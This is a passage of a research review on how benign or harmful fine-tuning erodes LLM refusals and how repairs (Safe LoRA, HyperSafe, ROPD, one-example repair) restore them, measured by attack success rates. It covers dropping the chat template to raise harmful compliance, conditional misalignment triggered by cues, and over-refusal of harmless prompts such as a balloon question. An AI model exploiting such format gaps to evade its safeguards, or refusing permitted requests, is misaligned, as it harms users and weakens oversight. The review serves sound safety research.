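Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, made the same comparison for harmful requests. On average, supervised training raised the rate of harmful replies by 24.8 points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.2 points. They conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable answers avoids the trade-off, but the models had not learned equally well. The table shows four versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The last column gives the rate of harmful replies on their largest test, a set of 1,000 harmful requests.

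| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | Harmful replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.3 | 81.6 | 9.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.7 | 82.2 | 15.7 |
| Supervised (OpenThinker) | 60.0 | 93.2 | 27.5 |
| Supervised (s1.1) | 53.3 | 91.6 | 50.3 |

Reinforcement learning improved the AIME score by one problem out of 30, so a small loss of safety is what we would expect if the competition view were right. The runs with larger gains started from pretrained models, which had fewer refusals to lose. In one of these runs, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.6% to 78.2%, while harmful replies rose only from 26.1% to 28.2%.

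The two supervised models are more informative because they started from the same original model and ended with similar mathematical skill. Harmful replies still rose by 17.6 points in OpenThinker and 40.4 in s1.1, so something other than skill must account for most of the difference. The comparison doesn't control for the size of the weight changes or for the style or content of the training replies, so any of these could be responsible.

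Cho and colleagues also offer a proof. Let g be the chance that a way of replying gives a correct answer, s the chance that it is safe, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. Ideal reinforcement learning then changes average safety by

covariance(s, w) / average(w), where w = exp(g / β)

with both quantities taken over the original model's replies. If correctness and safety are independent, the change is zero. However, the proof finds the best replies to each request separately. Nothing in it allows training on mathematics to alter the replies to harmful requests, and that spillover is what needs explaining.

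### Safety loss as forgetting

Researchers in continual learning study how to teach a network one task after another without erasing what it learned earlier. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) applied methods from this field to refusals. They safety-trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then used LoRA to train it on school mathematics, film reviews or code. The table shows ASR and task accuracy for four of the methods.

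| Method | Mathematics: ASR, accuracy (%) | Film reviews: ASR, accuracy (%) | Code: ASR, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0, 24.8 | 6.2, 95.4 | 46.4, 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8, 23.8 | 1.6, 92.2 | 8.7, 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7, 20.4 | 2.1, 94.5 | 4.3, 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9, 22.6 | 1.6, 95.4 | 0.4, 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5, 22.0 | 0.7, 94.4 | 0.5, 18.9 |

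The last two methods reuse a few hundred safety examples during fine-tuning. A-GEM uses them to correct the task gradient, much as NeuronGuard does, and dark experience replay trains the model to keep its original output scores on them. Both work impressively well, but as with other methods that add safety examples, their success is little evidence about why safety was lost.

Learning without forgetting uses no safety data during fine-tuning. It adds a penalty to the task loss,

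β ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where h(x) is the model's last layer of internal activity on a task request x, and h₀(x) is what that activity was before fine-tuning. Keeping the model's processing of mathematics problems close to the original was enough to preserve most refusals of harmful requests. This fits well with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting depends on how much behaviour on the new task has shifted. It also reduced mathematical accuracy by 4.4 points, and by 13.2 points in a separate test on Mistral-7B. Without the original models' accuracy, we can't tell what share of the new skill that represents.

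Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that matter most to the earlier task. It left ASR at 44.8% after fine-tuning on mathematics, and the model's accuracy on code was less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting individual weights evidently preserved refusals poorly here and left the model little room to learn.

A network can forget because training disturbs its weights unnecessarily or because the old and new tasks need different weights. These results therefore support generic disturbance as the cause only where a method keeps the refusals without giving up skill, as A-GEM did on film reviews and code.

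### Taking the noise out of an update

*Spectral Unforgetting* tests disturbance in another way, by removing noise from the fine-tuning update. Its method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and splits the result into directions ranked by strength. The paper treats the few strong directions as the useful part of the update and the many weak ones as noise that accumulated during training. For a square matrix, the method keeps only directions stronger than about 2.86 times the median strength. It needs no training data.

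The researchers tested its effect on safety in six fine-tuned models. WikiQA tests question answering, and MedQA tests medical knowledge. Each cell gives the scores of the original, fine-tuned and repaired models, in that order. The harm score runs from 0 to 1.

| Model and task | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, WinoGrande | 96.0, 81.0, 94.5 | 2.8, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.016, 0.016, 0.010 |
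| Qwen3.5-4B, WikiQA | 97.0, 100.0, 97.0 | 2.8, 15.6, 4.0 | 0.016, 0.008, 0.008 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MedQA | 95.0, 99.5, 91.5 | 2.0, 4.4, 1.2 | 0.008, 0.010, 0.013 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WinoGrande | 88.0, 75.5, 84.0 | 8.0, 3.6, 5.6 | 0.048, 0.140, 0.093 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WikiQA | 87.5, 84.5, 87.5 | 7.6, 4.4, 6.8 | 0.053, 0.057, 0.046 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MedQA | 87.5, 79.0, 84.0 | 7.6, 4.0, 5.2 | 0.054, 0.080, 0.066 |

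In the four models whose refusals had fallen, the method recovered 59% to 100% of the loss, although one of them had lost only 3 points. In the two Llama models whose harm scores had clearly risen, it reversed about half the rise. The other two Qwen models had become more likely to refuse, and removing the noise made them less likely to. The Qwen model trained on MedQA then refused fewer harmful requests than either the original or the fine-tuned model, and its harm score rose slightly.

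Noise removal mostly seems to return the model partway to the original. Refusals of harmless requests moved back along with refusals of harmful ones. Any method that shrinks the update might do the same, but the safety tests didn't include another such method for comparison. On general abilities, blending the original and fine-tuned weights repaired 76% of the damage, compared with 81% for noise removal, though it kept less of what fine-tuning had improved. Until the same blend is tested on refusals, the changes in refusals can't be credited to noise removal in particular.

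The results for the Qwen model trained on MedQA also complicate the idea that disturbing a model weakens refusals first. The model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 93.0% to 1.1%, but it refused more harmful requests than before.

### Why the content of the data matters

Similar amounts of harmless data can do different amounts of damage to safety under the same training settings, so the size and roughness of the changes are not all that matters. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2 on about 15,000 examples from Orca, the attack success rate was 0.0%. With a similar number from Dolly, it was 15.96%. The Orca model also scored higher on MT-Bench.

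Hsiung and colleagues propose that fine-tuning weakens safety more when the task data resemble the data used for safety training. To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B on general conversations together with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They chose the safety examples at random, or chose those whose internal representations were most or least similar to those of the task data. With 5,000 examples, all three models at first gave harmful replies to roughly 7% of requests. After training on Alpaca, the rates were 44.7% for the most similar examples, 41.3% for random ones and 39.7% for the least similar. After training on chat summaries, they were 39.0%, 36.7% and 35.7%.

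The order fits the hypothesis, but the differences are small compared with the overall loss. Even the least similar examples left the model more than 28 points less safe than before. With 1,000 examples, the order did not hold on Alpaca, where the randomly chosen examples did worst. The scores appear to come from 300 requests, so differences of 3 to 5 points could easily be chance. The largest difference with harmless task data, 10.3 points, came from a 13-billion-weight model trained on chat summaries.

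Kim and colleagues found, if anything, the opposite of what Hsiung and colleagues found. Orca was more similar to a safety dataset than Dolly or Alpaca, and it did the least harm. This is weak evidence against Hsiung's finding, because Kim and colleagues used a different measure of similarity and all three values were close to zero. But it suggests that similarity is not the main cause.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* provides much stronger evidence that content matters. The researchers first trained a model on unsafe replies and recorded the direction in which its weights moved. They obtained a safety direction in the same way, but from preference training. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and measured the drift along each direction:

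drift(t) = ⟨θ(t) − θ(0), V / ‖V‖⟩

where V is the safe or unsafe direction. Drift along the unsafe direction increased throughout training, while drift along the safe direction stayed near zero. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fastest part of the drift, then dropped below 1 although the drift had slowed. The pattern suggests that refusals tolerate some movement and then fail quickly.

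This alone does not show that the harmless data pushed the model specifically towards harm. The unsafe direction and the Dolly update both came from training the model to copy supplied replies, so they may share changes that any such training produces. Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar overlap between mathematics and harmful updates. A direction learned from other harmless replies would be a useful control.

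The researchers also used the directions to score each example by how much more it pushed the weights towards the unsafe direction than the safe one. They then trained separate models on sets of 1,000 Dolly examples, and ASR in Qwen3-8B was 71.3% for the riskiest set and 2.6% for the safest. Scores calculated with Llama-3.1 also ranked Alpaca or Dolly sets correctly for Qwen, with ASR ranging from 42.6% down to 1.6%, so the risk is partly a property of the data.

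When the number of examples and the training settings are fixed, the examples' content evidently has a very large effect on safety. But risky examples might also move the weights further or teach the model more. Examples that all push the weights in the same direction change them more than varied examples, whose effects partly cancel, so content could affect safety through the size of the change.

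### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would vary skill and weight change independently. Researchers would need a task that the original model does badly and a placebo dataset that teaches it nothing. They would train the model on each in two ways, one that changes the weights a little and one that changes them a lot. They would then select runs so that the two task runs gained equal skill and the two large weight changes were the same size.

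| Training run | Skill gained | Weight change | Prediction if skill drives out safety | Prediction if disturbance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, gentle | None | Small | Refusals survive | Refusals survive |
| Placebo, rough | None | Large | Refusals survive | Refusals fall |
| Task, gentle | Large | Small | Refusals fall | Refusals survive |
| Task, rough | Large | Large | Refusals fall | Refusals fall |

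The middle two rows distinguish the causes because each has only one of them. Suppose ASR rises by 1 point after gentle training on the placebo, 20 after rough training on the placebo, 4 after gentle training on the task and 25 after rough training on the task. Compared with gentle training, rough training then adds 19 points with the placebo and 21 with the task, an average of 20. Learning the task adds 3 points under gentle training and 5 under rough, an average of 4. Disturbance would therefore cause most of the loss of safety, and skill a small part.

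The view that refusals are shallow implies that they will fail before more deeply learned abilities wherever there is a loss, but not which rows will lose them. To test the effect of content, researchers could add a second task dataset that matches the first in both skill gained and size of weight change. If the two still differed in ASR, the difference would have to come from what the examples contain or the direction in which they change the weights.

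The model's own replies to harmless requests would make a good placebo. At the start of training, they exert no average pull on the weights, because

Σ p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = 0

where the sums run over every possible reply y to a request x. Small batches and a high learning rate would still move the weights by chance. A second placebo could use equally good replies from a different model, which would change the style without adding skill. If only the second placebo removed refusals at the same weight change, the shift in the model's replies would matter more than the distance its weights had travelled.

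Matching may be difficult because some tasks may require large weight changes. No gentle run will reach the required skill on those tasks, and the third row will stay empty. For tasks where it can be filled, Qi and colleagues' slow start provides early evidence. It prevented most of the loss of refusals on chat summaries without reducing skill, which is hard to explain if learning to summarise drives out refusals. A full test would also compare the weight changes and include the placebo.

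Restoring safety with little training can't replace this experiment, because the repair starts after the damage and may work equally well whatever caused it. If random noise removed one model's refusals, mathematics training removed another's, and a single safety example restored both, the repairs would look identical. The second model's recovery would show that mathematical skill and refusals can coexist, but not whether the model lost its refusals because it learned mathematics or because the training disrupted them incidentally.

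## Whether the repaired model keeps its new skill

The argument from easy repair holds only if the repaired model keeps nearly all of what fine-tuning taught it. As evidence, researchers usually cite a score on the new task that hardly changes when the refusals return. Some reported scores support this and others contradict it, and even a good score can miss most of the damage a repair does.

### Working out the share of skill retained

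The skill-retained sums for three reported results are below. The first result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained Mistral-7B on school mathematics (GSM8K) and then repaired it with one safety example. The other two come from Huang and colleagues, who trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on two kinds of safety data.

One safety example: (51.2 − 28.5) / (51.5 − 28.5) = 22.7 / 23.0 = 0.99

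Long safety reasoning: (56.3 − 40.8) / (63.4 − 40.8) = 15.5 / 22.6 = 0.69

Short refusals: (32.5 − 40.8) / (63.4 − 40.8) = −8.3 / 22.6 = −0.37

A negative value means the repaired model does the task worse than the original model did before it learned the skill. The short refusals erased the whole gain from reasoning training, plus a further 37% of that amount. This doesn't prove the model has lost the knowledge, since over-refusal or shorter thinking would also lower its scores.

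The average also hides differences between tests. The table shows the skill retained on each, with the hardest test for the fine-tuned model first.

| Test | Long safety reasoning | Short refusals |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 57% | −14% |
| GPQA | 61% | −28% |
| MATH500 | 84% | −62% |

After training on long safety reasoning, the model kept less of its skill on the harder tests. Perhaps a repair first damages the abilities that are barely within a model's reach. But training on short refusals did the most damage on the easiest test, and AIME has so few questions that one more correct answer would have raised the 57% to 71%.

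*AdvChain* (2025), a paper on a gentler method of safety training for reasoning models, shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Its 7B model gained 0.6 points on MATH500 but lost 2.0 on AIME and 1.1 on a coding test. The drops are small, but testing only on MATH500 would have shown an improvement.

### The one-example repair on twelve more tasks

The figure of 0.99 comes from the group that invented the repair. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) tried the same repair on two models they had fine-tuned on 12 tasks, and it did much worse. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3-8B.

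| Task | Score: original, fine-tuned, repaired | Skill retained |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 39.1, 87.2, 87.2 | 100% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 44.8, 88.1, 87.2 | 98% |
| Natural Questions (short answers) | 35.6, 77.4, 55.9 | 49% |
| OpenHermes (general instructions) | 24.8, 54.9, 16.4 | −28% |
| ARC (school science) | 87.7, 86.6, 18.8 | no gain to retain |
| Average of all 12 | 47.7, 69.3, 54.0 | 29% |

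The repair barely reduced performance on about half of the tasks but severely reduced it on the others. Qwen2-7B averaged 67%, and two tasks accounted for most of the loss. The repaired Llama scored 18.8% on ARC, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it had probably stopped answering in the expected form or started refusing, rather than lost its knowledge of school science.

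These results come from a comparison in a paper on a rival method, and the paper's table of training settings leaves out the one-example repair. The settings matter because Zhang and colleagues found that pushing slightly too hard towards safety made a model reject harmless requests. That may have happened here, since the repaired Llama gave harmful answers to 0.7% of one set of requests, compared with 4.0% for the original. Still, the comparison shows that the repair doesn't always preserve a model's new skill.

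The first two rows also show a weakness of the formula. The original Llama scored 39.1% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would get about half right. It must often have given the right answer in the wrong format. Much of the skill that fine-tuning added was therefore answering in the required format, which may be easier to preserve than an ability to solve harder problems.

### Safe LoRA on models chosen for accuracy

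The more a model learns during fine-tuning, the more skill a repair can destroy. In Zhang and colleagues' DataRx experiments, higher learning rates generally raised task accuracy but also did more damage to safety. A study that uses too low a learning rate may therefore test its repair on a model that has gained little skill and lost little safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should first decide what the model should learn, then choose the training settings that teach it best, as a company would. They used LoRA to fine-tune four chat models (Llama 1B and 8B, and Qwen 4B and 8B) on five datasets. GSM8K, ARC, BoolQ and Science10k, which has harder science questions with worked reasoning, all have answers that a program can check. The fifth dataset was Alpaca. For each model and dataset, they tried two LoRA ranks and two choices of which layers to adapt, and tested the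 model after each of five passes through the data.

The safety test had 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. Llama Guard classified each reply as harmful or not, and a second classifier labeled whether it complied with the request. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to another language model (here the old GPT-2). High perplexity is a rough sign that a reply makes no sense.

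The share of harmful replies generally rose in the first one or two passes and then fell, while accuracy kept rising. In five of the 16 combinations of model and checkable task, the most accurate fine-tuned model gave fewer harmful replies than the original, so there was no lost safety to restore.

They then tested Safe LoRA, which projects part of the fine-tuning update onto the directions of alignment training. For each Safe LoRA model, the table shows the version with the fewest harmful replies and the version with the highest accuracy.

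| Model and task | Accuracy (%): original, fine-tuned, safest, most accurate | Harmful replies (%): original, fine-tuned, safest, most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Science10k | 26.1, 55.4, 46.3, 47.4 | 9.4, 10.8, 6.0, 8.3 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 45.9, 68.5, 49.7, 67.8 | 5.1, 6.9, 2.5, 3.2 |
| Llama 8B, Science10k | 48.1, 74.1, 67.7, 69.9 | 5.1, 3.6, 3.3, 6.7 |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 57.7, 72.8, 78.1, 79.1 | 27.0, 8.5, 6.6, 6.9 |
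| Qwen 8B, Science10k | 23.7, 77.7, 67.8, 75.9 | 6.8, 5.7, 6.6, 9.7 |

Safe LoRA reduced the accuracy of both Llama models on every task, apart from one tie on ARC. In the second row, the safest version kept only 17% of the new mathematical skill, while the most accurate version kept 97% and still gave fewer harmful replies than the original model. Depending on which version one reports, the same set of runs can show that Safe LoRA removes most of the skill or almost none of it.

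The Qwen models behaved differently. On GSM8K, Safe LoRA made the 4B model more accurate and safer. On Science10k, it made the 8B model worse on both measures, whichever version one picks. Since Safe LoRA can reduce skill and safety together, it is clearly not just trading one for the other.

The table probably overstates Safe LoRA's safety. The researchers chose the plain fine-tuned model for its accuracy alone, but chose the safest Safe LoRA version from 20 candidates. They should have compared it with the safest of the 20 plain candidates.

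### When the judge mistakes nonsense for harm

Safe LoRA's largest apparent success in the paper is on ARC, which teaches a model to reply with a single letter. Fine-tuning the Qwen 4B model on ARC raised the rate of harmful replies from 27.0% to 48.7%, and the safest version of Safe LoRA lowered the rate to 4.5%. By the usual formula, this repair recovered 204% of the lost safety.

The model may have lost little safety here, since this is one of the cases in which Llama Guard marked single-letter replies unsafe. After training on BoolQ, the Llama 8B model replied "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard marked this unsafe even though the reply contained no instructions. Safe LoRA made the models trained on ARC and BoolQ more coherent, so Llama Guard was again classifying sentences.

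An invented example shows how this can produce a repair out of nothing. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests. Fine-tuning makes half of its replies single letters, and the judge marks 40% of those unsafe. The measured rate is then

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

If a repair makes the model write sentences again, the rate returns to 5%. The repair then seems to have restored all the lost safety, even though the model had never become more willing to help with harmful requests. The opposite error can also occur. A judge that checks for compliance may count gibberish as a refusal, which makes a repair that only broke the model look successful.

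This problem doesn't explain the loss of refusals in general, because models in many of the experiments described earlier gave fluent, detailed answers to harmful requests. But even when replies are coherent, the result can depend on the choice of prompts or judge. After training on GSM8K, the Llama 8B model gave fewer harmful replies than the original on one of the four sets of prompts and more on another. As the Llama 1B model trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard rated its replies less harmful, while the other judge rated them more compliant.

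Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. They also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the new task, so that a model trained on multiple-choice questions is tested on harmful multiple-choice questions. Rewriting the requests seems the better remedy because it tests the model in the format people will use. Their evidence is limited to fairly small models, LoRA and English.

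### Refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon

A repaired model can keep its task score and still become less useful by refusing harmless requests. *XSTest* (2023) introduced the standard test for this, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A well-calibrated model should answer them all, but GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of them.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that ordinary scores can badly miss the problem. Kim and Kim fine-tuned pretrained models, which had not yet learned to refuse, on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples. Some safety replies contained a stock refusal followed by reasons, some only the refusal, and some only the reasons. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with general ability averaged over six tests, including MMLU and GSM8K.

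| Safety replies in training | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless look-alikes answered (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and reasons | 2 | 39 | 54.1 |
| Refusal only | 3 | 48 | 53.9 |
| Reasons only | 2 | 71 | 53.3 |

The models differ by less than a point in general ability but by 32 points in the share of harmless requests they answer. The one trained on refusals with reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When the reasons named the specific thing the user had asked for, the share of harmless requests answered rose to 80%. However, leaving out the stock refusal weakened safety slightly on a second set of harmful requests, raising the share answered from 2% to 6%.

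*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a plausible explanation. Harmful requests contain harmless as well as harmful wording, and a model trained to refuse them learns to treat both as reasons to refuse. A repair that uses one curt refusal could easily have this effect, because the model has no contrasting example to learn from.

Safety training can increase refusals of harmless prompts by much more than it reduces successful attacks. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8B model only on difficult harmful prompts cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, but raised the model's refusals of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. Based on a control, the researchers attributed the added refusals to the safety data rather than to LoRA training in general.

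Reasoning models also refuse more harmless prompts after repair. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a 7B model refused 36.4% of harmless XSTest prompts after repair with STAR-1, up from 1.6% before. Sun and colleagues also found a rise after the same repair.

### What a fair test would include

The score on the new task is still necessary, with the original model's score beside it. *RefusalGuard* (2026), for example, reports that its way of preserving refusals cost 1.7 points of accuracy on medical questions compared with ordinary LoRA, which is trivial if fine-tuning had added 30 points and serious if it had added 3. A fair test would also add:

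- General ability. After their one-example repair of Llama-2, Zhang and colleagues found MMLU within 0.1 points of the original and no change in chat quality. A rival method in the same comparison kept 91% of the new database skill but lost 2.6 points on MMLU, which the task score alone would not have revealed.
- Over-refusal, judged by reading the replies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) follows the common practice of searching for refusal words. This would miss a reply that lectures the user about balloon safety without ever saying sorry, so Kim and Kim had a model judge look for partial and overcautious answers.
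- Output quality. Perplexity catches gibberish but not a dull or evasive answer. Mou and colleagues found that training all of a Qwen model's weights on a mixture of safety and general data nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks but substantially damaged its open-ended writing.
- Harder items from the new task. A model that has learned school mathematics may still get the easy problems right after a repair that has cost it the difficult ones.

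No repair covered so far has passed all of these tests.

### Putting the refusals outside the model

One way to keep the skill is to leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged. HyperSafe adds a side network, about 3% to 4% of the model's size, that uses the model's internal activity to score how likely each prompt is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

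Aliev and colleagues first fine-tuned a base model on 18 datasets and trained a side network for each version, using about 7,000 harmful examples. They then trained another network, called a hypernetwork, to predict the side network's weights from the fine-tuned model's average activity on 50 ordinary prompts. The hypernetwork can produce a side network for a newly fine-tuned model in under a minute, without training one.

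On 12 tasks that the hypernetwork was not trained on, the average share of harmful answers fell from 19–31%, depending on the model and test, to below 1%. Llama-3-8B kept 96% of its new skill and Qwen2-7B kept 99%.

Since the weights don't change, nearly all of the drop in accuracy must come from the side network blocking harmless prompts. Llama's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, so the side network probably blocked at least 3.5% of the articles. News articles often describe violence and crime, which may have triggered it. Aliev and colleagues did not use a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where the network would probably make more such mistakes. When they left out part of the training on safe prompts, average accuracy on four tasks fell from 61.6% to 48.9% because the network blocked so many of the tasks' prompts.

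It is doubtful that this restores the model's safety. The side network does rely on what the fine-tuned model computes about a prompt, so information about harm must have survived fine-tuning. But Lee and colleagues found nearly as much of that information in models that had never had safety training, and the decision to refuse comes from weights that Aliev and colleagues trained separately on harmful examples. HyperSafe is also stricter than the original model. In one test, it gave harmful answers to 0.1% of the requests, compared with about 4% for the original.

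The side networks seem fairly generic. Aliev and colleagues took side networks generated for models fine-tuned with LoRA and attached them, unchanged, to models fine-tuned on the same tasks with all the weights, where they worked just as well. Reading the model's internal activity may also help. HyperSafe caught every harmful prompt in one set, while Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier that doesn't use that activity, missed 6.5% of them. Trying a single side network on all 12 models would test whether each model needs its own.

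This may not matter to a company that controls how people use its model, because users get the skill and the refusals together. But it matters a good deal to the argument based on how easily safety can be restored. HyperSafe shows that a slightly larger system can have both, but not whether the two compete for the same weights, because it doesn't test whether those weights can do both jobs on their own. Anyone who runs the fine-tuned model without the side network gets the unsafe model back.

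## Whether restored refusals hold under other conditions

The argument from cheap repair assumes both that the model keeps its new skill and that the repair brings back the same safety that fine-tuning removed. Researchers usually support the second assumption with a low attack success rate (ASR) on a public set of harmful requests, put as direct questions in the model's usual chat format. But a repair that trains on the same kind of question in the same format may teach only a narrow rule, such as apologising when a message resembles the training questions. The original model's refusals may have covered a much wider range of requests and formats.

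A single test can miss unsafe behavior that appears under other conditions. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined a Llama-2 chat model that others had fine-tuned on medical data. The model's attack success rate (ASR) on 100 standard harmful requests was 0%. Changing how the model picked its words raised the rate to 1.4%, and also leaving out the chat format raised it to 18.4%.

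It is tempting to blame the medical training for the 18.4%. But the table that gives these figures has no row for the original Llama-2, which may have been just as unreliable without its chat format. The right yardstick for a repaired model is the original model under the same conditions, not zero:

Excess ASR = A repaired − A original, both under condition c

If the old safety has returned, the excess should be near zero in every condition, including those in which the original did badly.

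### Prompt templates

A chat model reads one continuous stream of text. Software wraps each message in a fixed prompt template, which marks where the user's turn starts and ends and often includes a system prompt. Safety training normally uses the model's own template, so a harmful request without it looks less like the ones the model learned to refuse.

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *When Safety Routing Breaks*, made the template part of the experiment in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on database queries, chat summaries or shell commands, mixed with 1,500 harmful examples, so the fine-tuning was not benign. ASR rose to about 60%.

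The experiments used three templates: a plain one with minimal wrapping, the model's own chat template, and a custom one that an attacker might invent. The template could differ between the fine-tuning data, the repair data and the test. A Qwen model judged the replies to 700 harmful requests that were not used in training.

### A repair with two teachers

Their own repair method, ROPD, trains the damaged model to imitate two frozen models. On harmful requests it imitates the original model, which mostly refuses. On task examples it imitates the fine-tuned model, which has the skill. At each token, the loss is

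Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)] + q(rest) log [q(rest) / p(rest)]

where q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the probability in the model under repair, and the sum runs over the teacher's 50 most likely tokens. The last term lumps all other tokens together, which avoids comparing the whole vocabulary one token at a time.

Suppose the sum includes only two tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 while the damaged model gives them 0.2 and 0.1. All other tokens together get 0.1 from the teacher and 0.7 from the damaged model, so the loss is 0.88 + 0.14 − 0.19, or about 0.82. Training lowers the loss by moving the damaged model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

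The model starts as an exact copy of the teacher used for task examples, so the loss on those examples is zero until the safety training begins to change the model. This teacher helps the model keep its task skill, but it may matter less than one would expect. When the researchers removed the task teacher in one Llama-2 run, the share of correct database queries fell only from 60.7% to 56.3%.

### How much of the failure is inherited

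In the most informative comparison, shown in the table, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on database queries and harmful replies in its chat template, repaired it with each method in that template, and then tested it in both the chat and plain templates. Before repair, it got 61.1% of the queries right and had an attack success rate (ASR) of 62.1% in the chat template.

| Model | Chat template: correct queries, ASR (%) | Plain template: correct queries, ASR (%) | Excess ASR in plain template (points) |
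|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0, 1.7 | 0.0, 18.6 | – |
| ROPD | 62.6, 2.4 | 59.8, 19.7 | 1.1 |
| SSRD | 58.2, 3.1 | 45.8, 22.3 | 3.7 |
| RESTA | 60.0, 6.3 | 35.1, 24.1 | 5.5 |
| Soft-SFT | 35.8, 6.3 | 0.1, 36.4 | 17.8 |
| Rollback | 58.8, 30.9 | 29.7, 42.3 | 23.7 |

SSRD corrects the model's internal activity. Soft-SFT, from Qi and colleagues, is a token-weighted form of training. Rollback, from Yang and colleagues, returns some weights to their old values. RESTA is the safety-vector method.

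In the plain template, the original Llama-2 already answered 18.6% of the requests. ROPD has an ASR of 19.7% there, and the four rival methods have ASRs of 22% to 42%. Guo, Ma and colleagues conclude that all these repairs depend on the prompt and that no method has durably fixed the weights, but most of the apparent failure of ROPD, SSRD and RESTA is inherited from the original model. With 700 requests, ROPD's excess of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance.

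Soft-SFT supports the conclusion that restored refusals depend on format much better than Rollback does. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 6.3% in the template used for repair, but about twice the original model's in the plain template. Rollback's ASR was already 30.9% in the repair template, so its result in the plain template shows a weak repair more than a dependence on format.

A second Llama-2 run, this time with the plain template for both fine-tuning and repair, supports the more favourable reading of ROPD. When the model was tested in the plain template, ROPD cut ASR from 62.7% to 20.1%, compared with 18.6% for the original model. In the chat template, it cut ASR from 26.6% to 2.4%, compared with 1.7% for the original. ROPD recovered 97% of the lost safety in both templates. If the target were an ASR of zero, the repair would seem to have failed in the plain template and succeeded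 in the chat template.

Gemma is a more extreme case. The original model had an ASR of 2.4% in its chat template and 49.9% in the custom one. Rollback, carried out and tested in the custom template, left ASR at 50.6%, almost the same as the original model's. ROPD reached 9.3% in the same test, far below the original model, which was meant to be its safety teacher. Imitation alone doesn't explain that, so ROPD must also have added refusals or made some replies look harmless to the judge for another reason.

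In these baselines, the original Llama-2 was 11 times as likely to give a harmful answer in the plain template as in the chat template. This also undermines the paper's explanation of why ROPD works, which is that the original model's refusals are largely independent of the template, so a model that imitates them will refuse in any format.

### Repairing in the wrong format

Some of the dependence on format is not inherited from the original model. After Llama-2 learned harmful replies in the chat template, repairing it with ROPD on 1,500 examples in the plain template left ASR in the chat template at 35.6%, compared with 1.7% for the original model. Using 1,500 examples in the chat template instead lowered it to 2.4%. Increasing the plain-template examples to 6,500 lowered ASR only to 26.0%, which recovered 60% of the lost safety, while 6,500 chat-template examples recovered practically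 all of it.

Mismatched repairs can also destroy the skill. After the same chat-template fine-tuning, repairing Llama-2 with RESTA in the plain template left it with 3.6% correct queries and an ASR of 53.1%, both measured in the plain template. When RESTA was applied in the chat template instead, the model scored 35.1% correct queries in the plain template, so the skill had been available in that format. Soft-SFT scored 0.0% correct queries in the mismatched test, with an ASR of 49.9%. In one Gemma run, rollback left an ASR of 0.1% and only 1.7% correct queries, which probably means the model was broken rather than safe.

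Every query score for the original Llama-2 was zero, probably because the scoring requires an exact match and a chat model surrounds its query with explanation. The query scores therefore partly measure the habit of replying with only a query, which a change of template could easily disturb.

Format dependence also occurs outside repairs. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that reasoning models remain sensitive to format changes after safety training, even when they do well in the usual format. A related danger arises when the fine-tuning data are harmful. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models trained on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, with harmless data mixed in or added afterwards. Some behaved well on ordinary tests but badly when the prompt contained cues from the bad data. A test that leaves out the format of the fine-tuning data could miss such failures.

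### Displaced or erased

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, by Thong Bach and colleagues, argues most directly that the original safe behaviour survives fine-tuning. The paper claims that fine-tuning moves this behaviour to less influential parts of the weights, and that a small, targeted update can recover it.

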